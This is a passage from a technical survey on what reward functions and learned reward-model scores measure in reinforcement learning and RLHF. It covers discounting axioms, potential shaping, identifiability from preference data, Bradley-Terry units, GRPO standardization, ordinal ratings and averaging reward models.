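This means that putting t first multiplies the difference in value between any two futures by γ(t). Suppose, for example, that A is worth 6, B is worth 0, and t has no reward and a discount of 0.5. The first gamble gives a two-thirds chance of 3, and the second gives a one-third chance of 6, so both are worth 2. When the discount is 1, the axiom means that if A and B are equally likely, it doesn't matter which of them comes after t.

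The theorem is that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) represents them, where h is any history. The rewards are again unique up to a positive factor. Bowling and colleagues have also formalized this result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They relate it to the earlier theorems by showing that their axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness if the discount could be any positive number, and to additivity if the discount were always 1. Their version excludes the double-points bonus, which needs a multiplier of 2. It does allow a discount of 0, which makes everything after a step irrelevant, as at the end of an episode.

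So preferences determine the discount factor as well as the rewards, and changing the unit or zero can't alter it. A designer who lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 has chosen a different goal. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* treats a reward function and its discount factor as a pair that determines a ranking of trajectories.

The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. For Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whether it is true depends on what we mean by a goal. If a goal is a list of the right action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because we can give a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for any other. If a goal is a complete ranking of gambles over trajectories, an ordinary sum requires additivity, and preferences that are only memoryless need a multiplier too. Bowling and colleagues count discounted sums as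 sums, so for them the hypothesis holds exactly when the five axioms do. They also explain that the fifth axiom makes the reward depend only on the latest step. Without it, we could still define the reward for a step as the rise in utility it brings, but calculating that rise might require the agent's entire history.

Some common goals break the axioms. A designer may want a taxi to earn as much as possible while keeping its average score on an energy budget at 0 or above. Any plan within the budget then beats any plan outside it. Consider three plans:

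| | Average earnings | Average budget score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 0 |
| Plan B | 10 | −1 |
| Plan C | 0 | 1 |

The designer prefers A to B, because B breaks the budget. But an even chance of B or C meets the budget and earns 5, while an even chance of A or C earns only 2. Mixing in C reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the hypothesis does not cover some constrained goals.

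They also consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. The agent is penalised for the variance of its total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. No reward function that ignores the first reward can make this the best behaviour. The designer can make it optimal by including the first reward in the state, but an expected sum of rewards still can't rank every policy by its average minus a variance penalty.

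Some goals can't be expressed as a sum of rewards even when there is no risk. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and must leave the light on in exactly one of them. If each reward depends only on the room and the action, each room contributes separately to the return. The returns of the two acceptable policies (on and off, off and on) then add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho recount a theorem that in every finite environment, some set of acceptable policies has this problem. Here too, the designer can enlarge the state, this time by adding the other room's light.

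Other formalisms can express more goals but tend to be harder to optimize. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, such as logical formulas about what must eventually happen. They find none that can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimize with current methods. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies a compromise that adds a running total of past rewards to the state. According to Abel and Ho, this allows goals such as keeping the total within a range.

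Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom, so that safety can take strict priority over everything else. Each reward is then a list of numbers, and the multipliers become matrices. The agent compares expected returns by the first number and uses later ones only to break ties. The admissible transformations now include adding any multiple of the first number to the second. Suppose plan A scores −0.1 for safety and 5 for speed, and plan B scores −0.2 and 9. Adding 100 times the safety score to the speed score changes the second number to −5 for A and −11 for B. A still ranks first because its safety score is higher, but B no longer has the higher second number. Comparing second numbers is therefore meaningful only between plans with equal safety scores.

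### Extra rewards that cancel out

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of it, potential shaping, that never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When an action takes the agent from s to s', the new reward is

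R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra terms in the discounted return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless episode the first term shrinks to 0 if the potentials are bounded. Every policy that starts in s₀ then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

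If an episode ends, the first term may not vanish. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the one that can change the best policy, since it depends on where the episode ends. Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively why this is needed. Each step takes back the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back its potential.

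This also explains when we can shift a reward's zero. With γ = 0.9, give every state except the terminal ones a potential of −20. Each step before the last gains 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2, and the last step gains 20 because the terminal potential is 0. The discounted total of these gains is exactly 20, however long the episode is. So we may add 2 to every reward except the last if we add 20 to the last, which makes up for the 2s the agent would have collected had the episode continued. If we added only 2 to the last reward, short episodes would be penalized relative to long ones.

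The original guarantee applies to fixed potentials. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods in which the extra rewards or similar guidance change during training, for example as the agent's estimates improve. Designers of these methods have to check whether the guarantee still applies.

People may judge behaviour by something closer to a shaped reward than to the original one. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding toward a wall but not yet hitting it, and another shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape has cost anything so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare segments by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short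 of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

(best return possible from its start) − (rewards received + best return possible from its end)

Without discounting, regret is the sum of shaped rewards with the sign reversed, where the potential of a state is the best return possible from it. Suppose the best possible return is 0 at the start of the first segment and −50 at its end, so the segment's regret is 50. In the second segment, the best possible return rises from −1 to 0 and the scrape gives a reward of −1, so the regret is 0. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than sums of rewards did in a simple grid world that resembled driving. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on sums can fail to, for example when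 episodes vary in length.

### What data can reveal about a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to check whether a kind of data is good enough for a particular use. The data can't rule out a transformation of the reward if the transformed reward would have produced the same data. The data are good enough if none of these transformations would change the result of the use. This is the test of meaningfulness in another form, where the data determine the admissible transformations and the result of the use is the conclusion being tested.

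Besides potential shaping and changes of unit, their results involve two kinds of transformation. One changes the rewards of steps that can't occur. The other, which they call S'-redistribution, moves reward between the states an action can lead to while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 can become 2 and 2.

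The table gives their main results for environments with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and unlimited data. "Noisy" comparisons favour the higher return with a probability that depends on the difference in returns, as in the Bradley-Terry-Luce system, and the noise level is known. A complete trajectory begins in a starting state and continues forever. If it reaches a terminal state, it stays there with rewards of 0.

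| Data | Transformations of reward left open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each optimal action | Any that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who takes better actions more often, in a known way | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
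| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible steps, changes of unit and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and their zero | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least changes of unit, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps | Not always |
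| Preferences among gambles over complete trajectories | The three kinds in the row above, and no others | Yes |

Perfectly accurate comparisons are less informative than noisy ones because they show only an order, which doesn't settle choices among gambles. Suppose one action earns 1 for certain and another earns 3 or 0 with equal probability, and the episode then ends. Changing the 3 to 1.5 makes the risky action worse on average instead of better, but doesn't change any comparison between trajectories. Noisy comparisons can distinguish the two cases. With a standard level of noise, people would pick a return of 3 over a return of 1 about 88% of the time, but 1.5 over 1 only about 62% of the time. This works only if the noise has the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences.

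The favourable result for noisy comparisons of fragments also assumes that people compare fragments of any length, including an empty one. Comparing one step with no steps fixes the zero of the reward. The datasets that Knox and colleagues describe pair fragments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step would not change the comparisons. A developer who wants to use the learned reward when episodes vary in length needs some comparisons between fragments of different lengths, or a zero from another source.

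The last row is consistent with Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose theorems leave only the unit of reward open, because the two results concern different preferences. Theirs cover trajectories that stop at any point, so we can find the reward for a step by comparing stopping before it with stopping after it. Preferences over complete trajectories don't include that comparison, so the designer can still move reward between earlier and later steps by potential shaping.

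Demonstrations fix the unit of reward if the demonstrator's level of randomness is known. Someone choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 might take the better action 73% of the time. With the same level of randomness, they would take it 88% of the time if the rewards were 2 and 0. Some agents behave this way because their objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. This bonus seems to violate independence, since the agent can prefer a random mixture of two equally good plans to either plan alone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own randomizing. It then derives both the reward and a discount that depends on the state and action. For agents with such a bonus, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potential shaping to general state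 and action spaces, which include continuous quantities such as the angle of a robot's arm.

Training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, so a developer may need a reward that ranks all policies correctly, not just one that identifies the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and a change of unit. The paper uses this result to define a distance between reward functions. Subtracting their numbers would be misleading. Multiplying a reward function by 100 changes its numbers a lot but leaves the ranking the same. Flipping the sign of a tiny reward reverses the ranking, even though the numbers barely change. The paper's distance therefore removes the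 effects of the three transformations before comparing the rewards. It is zero exactly when the rankings agree, and when it is small, optimizing one reward in place of the other can do only limited damage.

All of this assumes that the developer uses the reward in the environment it came from. In other environments, S'-redistribution can cause large errors. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1,000 and −996 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2, so demonstrations can't distinguish them. In a new environment where the action always leads to the second state, the first reward function gives −996 and the other gives 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the two environments, demonstrations in the original environment don't constrain the action's expected reward in the new one at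 all. Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the best policies whatever effects actions have, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

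## Scores learned from comparisons and ratings

A reward model can score any response to several decimal places, but the people who supplied its training data only chose between responses or picked labels. The questions they answered and the way the developer fitted the model determine which features of the scores reflect their judgments. Developers usually pool judgments from many people, who often disagree, and train the model as if a single judge had made them all. We first assume that there is only one judge.

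### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

The most common data are choices between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was, and preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa to one that named Jacob Zuma. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores to the choices using the Bradley-Terry model:

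P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

This is the model of paired choices described earlier, with r as the logarithm of an option's strength. Solving for the difference in scores gives

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A. If the judge picks A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. At 90% the gap is about 2.20, and at 50% it is 0.

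The logarithms of strengths are on a difference scale, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt then has its own zero, so score levels can't be compared across prompts.

Without a common zero across prompts, a developer can't use a fixed score as a cutoff for acceptable answers, a limitation that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also notes. One remedy is to score a reference answer to each prompt and check whether a new answer scores higher. Another is to compare answers to different prompts, which could establish a common zero if the judge has a standard that applies to both answers, such as how fully each one answers its own question. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*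 (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) finds no theoretical advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

The unit of the score comes from how consistently the judge chooses, which need not match how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two choices on which almost everyone would agree. One is between two answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. The other is between accurate health information and dangerously wrong medical advice. If the judge picks the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, both score gaps are 4.60.

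Developers rarely observe this consistency directly. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. A response in a reward model's training data has typically been compared only once. If A beat B in their only comparison, a larger gap between their scores always makes that result more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The reward model gives a finite gap because it generalizes from similar pairs and its training stops. The generalization and the stopping point both depend on the developer's choices as well as the judge's.

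### What each use of the scores requires

Some uses of a reward model require only that its scores put responses in the right order. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Applying any strictly increasing transformation to the scores leaves the same response on top. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict choice probabilities accurately, and that learning the true reward up to such a transformation is enough.

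Order is not enough for the usual form of training, which maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the new policy π produces. Suppose π is optimal, and consider moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The objective changes in proportion to

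[r(A) − β ln(π(A)/π₀(A))] − [r(B) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

This must be 0, because otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would improve the policy. Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = (π₀(A)/π₀(B)) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

So the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If π₀ makes A and B equally likely and A scores 1.10 higher, the best policy produces them in the ratio 75:25 when β is 1, the same ratio in which the judge picks them. When β is 0.5, the ratio is 90:10. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the ratio, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider spread of scores therefore has to choose β again.

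Another popular method, GRPO, standardizes the scores within a group of responses to one prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the formula:

A(y) = (r(y) − μ)/σ

where μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive values of A more likely and those with negative values less likely. The formula removes the unit and the zero, so an interval scale for each prompt is enough. An ordinal scale is not. If three responses score 0, 1 and 10, the middle one gets −0.59, but if they score 0, 9 and 10, it gets +0.59.

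Standardizing also gives every prompt's scores the same spread. If two answers to a medical question score 0 and 10, and two wordings of a greeting score 0 and 0.1, both pairs become −1 and 1. This removes a distortion if the original spreads were arbitrary, but it discards information if they reflected how much the choice between answers mattered.

Standardizing scores can also magnify differences that mean nothing. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One of them, Skywork, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Standardizing such scores would encourage some answers and discourage others even if every answer in the group were correct. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the reward model's uncertainty by switching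 off random parts of it and scoring again, then give the same reward to responses that it can't reliably distinguish. On tests of mathematics and following instructions, policies trained this way were never significantly worse than policies trained on the raw scores, and were often much better.

The table summarizes what the scores must get right for each use.

| Use of the scores | What they must get right |
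|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses | Order within each prompt |
| Training with a KL penalty | Gaps within each prompt, in a unit that suits β |
| Training on group-standardized scores | Relative sizes of gaps within each prompt |
| Choosing between models that do better on different prompts | Relative sizes of gaps across prompts |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Gaps from a common zero |

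### Trade-offs between prompts

A language model has limited capacity, so training that improves its answers to one prompt may make its answers to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum therefore start with the developer's preferences over whole models. They show that if these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some function r represents them, and the value of a model is the sum of π(y|x)r(x, y) over all prompts and responses. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form

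a × r(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0

The factor a must be the same for every prompt, but the constant b(x) can vary by prompt. So scores for different prompts share a unit but have separate zeros, as accuracy and clarity do in additive conjoint measurement. The constants cancel when we compare two models, because each model's probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The comparison therefore only needs score gaps, not score levels, to be comparable across prompts.

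Comparing two responses to the same prompt shows which is better, but not by how much. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons, however many, can always find the best available model.

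In the proof, two developers agree about which responses are better for each prompt. Only two models are available. The first does better on one prompt and the second on another, and the developers prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Both would answer every within-prompt comparison the same way, so an algorithm would receive the same data from both and choose the same model for both. One developer would therefore get the model they don't prefer.

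The theorem leaves open that some ordinal judgments may be adequate. A developer could ask whether correcting the medical error matters more than making the two stylistic improvements. The answer is only an order, but it compares gaps across prompts, and conjoint measurement builds a shared unit from rankings of this kind. The questions therefore don't have to ask for numbers, as long as they compare gaps across prompts.

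Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. For some of the data, labelers instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. Labelers said that giving an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. One high amount, 6.34, was for getting an explanation of common data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A low one, 0.13, was for getting the more formal of two accurate answers about the term "nuclear family".

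They then trained language models so that gaps in the implied reward matched the stated amounts as closely as possible. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

The most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could judge the models as wholes. In 401 cases, training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because a tie counted as a success for both. The experiment tests the amounts against a separate judgment, and its results suggest that the amounts can be added across prompts. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions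 of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have inflated the difference between the methods.

In a simulation, training on gaps produced 50% more reward than DPO. The "true" reward came from an existing reward model, and only the method trained on gaps saw the gaps in that reward. The result therefore shows how useful correct gaps would be, but not whether people can supply them.

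With the real amounts, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often in new data (51.6% for training on amounts and 51.1% for DPO). When the researchers weighted each case by its amount, training on amounts did better (56.7% against 52.8%). DPO did better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%). On Arena-Hard, which compares responses with GPT-4's, training on amounts raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%.

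Two of their arguments against the Bradley-Terry formula are weaker. They report that rewards trained on amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's rewards did. But DPO wasn't trained on amounts, and squared error also penalizes a model whose gaps have the right relative sizes but the wrong unit. They also observe that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution. But the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that distribution only for random variation in judgments of a single pair, not for how gaps vary from one pair to another.

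### When amounts of money count as cardinal

An amount of money has a ratio scale, but an improvement for which someone offers $5 is not necessarily worth five times as much as one for which they offer $1. Whitfill and Slocum need several assumptions to get from amounts to values:

- Each extra dollar matters equally to the labeler, so the value of money doesn't fall as the amounts grow.
- The labelers would really pay what they say. Nobody collected any money, although the researchers cite evidence that hypothetical and real offers are often similar.
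- Amounts for different prompts add up. Someone who would pay $5 for each of two improvements would pay $10 for both.
- Amounts from different labelers are comparable after the researchers divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This treats a typical improvement as equally valuable to everyone.

A labeler's offers for responses to a single prompt must also add up, which developers could easily test. A labeler who would pay $2 to move from response C to response B, and $3 to move from B to A, should offer $5 to move from C to A. The training method assumes this because it represents every amount as a difference between two scores. If the three offers were $2, $3 and $3, no scores could match them all. Developers could also check whether labelers are indifferent between one $5 improvement and five separate $1 improvements.

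Even correct amounts are useful only if the training method preserves them. Standardizing within groups would make a $5 improvement on one prompt count the same as a 5-cent improvement on another, discarding the information about size that labelers spent extra time providing.

### Ratings with ordered labels

Many datasets contain ratings, such as labels from 1 to 5, instead of amounts. Averaging these labels assumes that the steps between them are equal, as the earlier comparison of two assistants showed.

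*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* makes this assumption when scoring responses but not during training. Its reward model gives every response a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other, which depends only on the order of the ratings. To produce a single score, however, the model takes the average rating. If one response certainly deserves a 6 and another is equally likely to deserve a 3 or an 8, the average favours the first, by 6 to 5.5. Renumbering the 8 as 9.5 and the 9 as 10 would keep the ratings in the same order but favour the second response, by 6.25 to 6. Using the most probable rating instead avoids the assumption, but it reduced performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, largely because it produced so many ties. Scoring each response by the probability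 that its rating is higher than that of a reference response would also avoid the assumption, while keeping finer distinctions.

Ordinal regression is a way to learn from labels without giving them numerical values. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply it to comparisons that annotators graded from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Earlier methods turned such grades into numbers by hand. For example, the developers of Llama 2 tried requiring score margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades, called thresholds, together with the scores. If s is the score gap between two responses, the probability that the annotator's grade is above a threshold ζ is

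1 / (1 + exp(ζ − s))

Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones at −0.5, −1.5 and −3. For a gap of 1.10, the model predicts the grade +3 with probability 13%, +2 with 27%, +1 with 24% and 0 with 19%. Grades that favour the other response make up the remaining 17%. Calling the top grade 50 instead of 3 would not change these probabilities.

The method drops the assumption of equal steps but assumes that random variation in the grades has the same form and spread for every comparison, and that the thresholds are the same for every prompt. An annotator who calls one poem "significantly better" than another may mean significantly better for a poem. Then the thresholds don't mark the same difference in value for poems as for medical advice, and the gaps still can't settle trade-offs between the two kinds of response.

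Afsharrad and colleagues tested several methods on three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. In a separate test, it predicted the exact grade of new comparisons 29.7% of the time. When they trained older kinds of reward model and fitted thresholds afterwards, the best of these were right 16.1% of the time. They also report the average error in grades, 1.060 against 1.725, but this measure treats the grades as equally spaced, an assumption the method avoids. The RewardBench benchmark checks only which response scores higher. Randomly moving every training grade up or down by one barely changed accuracy on it (84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades), so high accuracy on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model has learned the strength of preferences.

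### Do two reward models share a unit?

Afsharrad and colleagues also compare their model's mistakes with those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, the ordinary model misranked 433 pairs and theirs misranked 282. These are counts, so the comparison is meaningful whatever units the scores are in. They then measure the error margin, which is how far the worse response scores above the better one. The average margin was 3.827 for the ordinary model and 0.501 for theirs, and they conclude that the mistakes became 87% less severe.

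This conclusion requires the two models to share a unit. Both use the logistic function, so in principle both measure gaps in log-odds. But Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a set of scores and thresholds sorts all the training examples correctly, multiplying them all by a number greater than 1 always improves the fit, so without a constraint the scores would grow without limit. To prevent this, they penalize large thresholds, which indirectly limits the scores too. The unit therefore depends partly on the strength of this penalty, which the ordinary model lacks because it has no thresholds.

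If we multiplied all the ordinal model's scores by 10, it would rank every pair as before and make the same 282 mistakes. But its average error margin would be 5.01, larger than the ordinary model's. So the reported margins don't show that the ordinal model's mistakes are less severe.

Dividing each model's average error margin by its average gap over all pairs would remove the unit. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report this ratio, but they do report that the same method's scores on another dataset typically settled at about 0 to 2 for preferred responses and about −1 to −2 for rejected ones, which suggests typical gaps between 1 and 4. The ordinal model's largest error margins, about 2.5, are not small compared with those gaps.

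Researchers could instead interpret the margins as levels of confidence. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.827 corresponds to a 98% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.501 to about 62%. The ordinary model would then be overconfident when it is wrong, which researchers could check by counting how often each model is right at each gap size. The raw margins would also matter if a developer trained with both models at the same β, but choosing β separately for each model would compensate for a difference in unit.

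### Learning strength from rankings

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use rankings of comparisons to learn how strong preferences are. Their method needs some signal of strength, such as how quickly the annotator chose, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. It groups the comparisons so that the signal should be reliable within each group, for example by annotator. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and fits scores so that stronger preferences tend to have larger gaps between the two options' scores.

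The fitting method treats the ranking as a series of draws. The probability that a comparison with gap s comes first is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the group. The method then removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for each later place. It puts a dummy item with a gap of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the gaps above 0, in favour of the preferred responses. If the group has only one comparison, the probability that it ranks above the dummy is exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

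The signal needs only an ordinal scale, which can differ between groups. For example, an annotator who takes twice as long over everything produces the same ranking. When a group includes several prompts, the ranking also compares gaps across prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't do. But this works only if the signal reflects differences in value.

In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. On MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences between texts, its results depended on which signal it used. Response time did not help, perhaps because the annotators had also been answering other questions. Annotators' own descriptions of their preferences as slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair raised it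 by 3.0 points.

Agreement has the same weakness as the Bradley-Terry unit. All four annotators would probably reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and all four would reject one with dangerous medical advice. Agreement, the signal that worked best, may therefore measure how obvious a preference is without measuring how much it matters.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring success by the correlation between the sizes of the true gaps and the sizes of the predicted gaps, across randomly chosen pairs of items. This correlation stays the same when the unit or the zero of either set of scores changes. It ignores which item is ahead, so researchers have to report accuracy as well. They can calculate the correlation exactly only when they know the true values, as in a simulation. Correlating the sizes of DPO's predicted gaps with the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's labelers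 stated would have been a fairer test of DPO than squared error.

Wang and colleagues build rewards from rankings using a generative reward model, a language model that writes a judgment about which of two responses is better. Developers often use the probability of its verdict as a reward, but that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 when the model reasons before answering. Wang and colleagues instead compare the responses in a group with one another and reward each in proportion to its number of wins. This raised the score on AlpacaEval2, a chatbot benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

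They argue that differences in reward then reflect differences in quality. But if the judgments form a consistent order, four responses always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether their true values are 10, 9, 8 and 1 or 10, 3, 2 and 1. After GRPO standardizes them, the rewards are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A win count measures how many other responses in the group a response beats. This is an absolute scale, but the count depends on what else is in the group. If the language model writes three more responses of middling quality, the difference between the best and the worst grows by three wins, although neither has changed. The benchmark result shows that order alone can be a better training signal than poorly calibrated probabilities, but it does not show that win counts measure quality gaps.

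### Averaging reward models

Developers may want to average several reward models so that the errors of one matter less, but the models' raw scores can differ widely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The mean score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. When scores are averaged to rank responses to one prompt, differences in mean don't affect the ranking, but differences in spread do. The variance was 12.0 for one model and less than 0.001 for another, so the first model's standard deviation was more than 100 times as large. An average of the two would almost always put responses in the same order as the first model alone.

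The Wimbledon example shows that the choice of unit can decide whether a right or a wrong answer wins. Juan Sebastián Cabal won the men's doubles with Farah in 2019, and Jack Sock won nothing. Skywork scores Cabal higher, and the other reward model, ArmoRM, scores Sock higher:

| Answer | Skywork | ArmoRM | Average | Average with ArmoRM's scores multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabal (right) | −15.4 | 0.031 | −7.68 | 7.8 |
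| Sock (wrong) | −18.8 | 0.035 | −9.38 | 8.1 |

Viswanathan and colleagues had to allow for the same difference when they decided which gaps were too small to count. They used a tolerance of 3 for Skywork and 0.008 for ArmoRM.

A common remedy is to standardize each model's scores before averaging, but the result then depends on which other answers are in the group. If we standardize over seven of the answers in the example, including Djokovic, Cabal's average is higher than Sock's (−0.54 versus −0.64). If we leave Djokovic out, Sock's average is higher (−0.44 versus −0.51). Djokovic's ArmoRM score is unusually high, so removing it shrinks the spread of ArmoRM's scores and gives more weight to the gap between its scores for Sock and Cabal, which favors Sock.

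Bradley-Terry scores should not need this treatment, because their unit is supposed to be log-odds. Averaging them amounts to taking the geometric mean of the strengths, so the ranking stays the same even if each model's strengths are in a different unit. But these two models' scores clearly aren't both in log-odds. ArmoRM scores the right answer, Djokovic, 0.053 above a wrong one, Martina Hingis. In log-odds, that would mean people prefer the right answer only 51% of the time. Skywork's gap of 20.6 would make the odds about 900 million to one.

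Developers can give the models a common unit by checking them against new choices from the same judge. They would multiply each model's scores by the factor that makes a gap of 1.10 correspond most closely to a 75% preference, a gap of 2.20 to a 90% preference, and so on. If no factor gives a reasonable fit, the model's scores need more than a change of unit. Once each model has a factor that fits, the models share a unit, and their separate zeros cancel within each prompt, so the ranking by average score is meaningful. But the unit still measures how consistently the judge chooses, so an average of calibrated models can't show whether a medical correction is worth more than a better greeting.

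## Adding up the values of different people

So far we have assumed that one judge supplied all the values. Most AI systems serve many people, and a developer who wants a single objective has to combine what they value. Adding up their utilities seems the obvious way to do this. Suppose two users have these utilities for options a and b:

| | a | b | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 1 | b |
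| User 2 | 3 | 1 | a |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | a |
| Sum after dividing user 2's utilities by 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | b |

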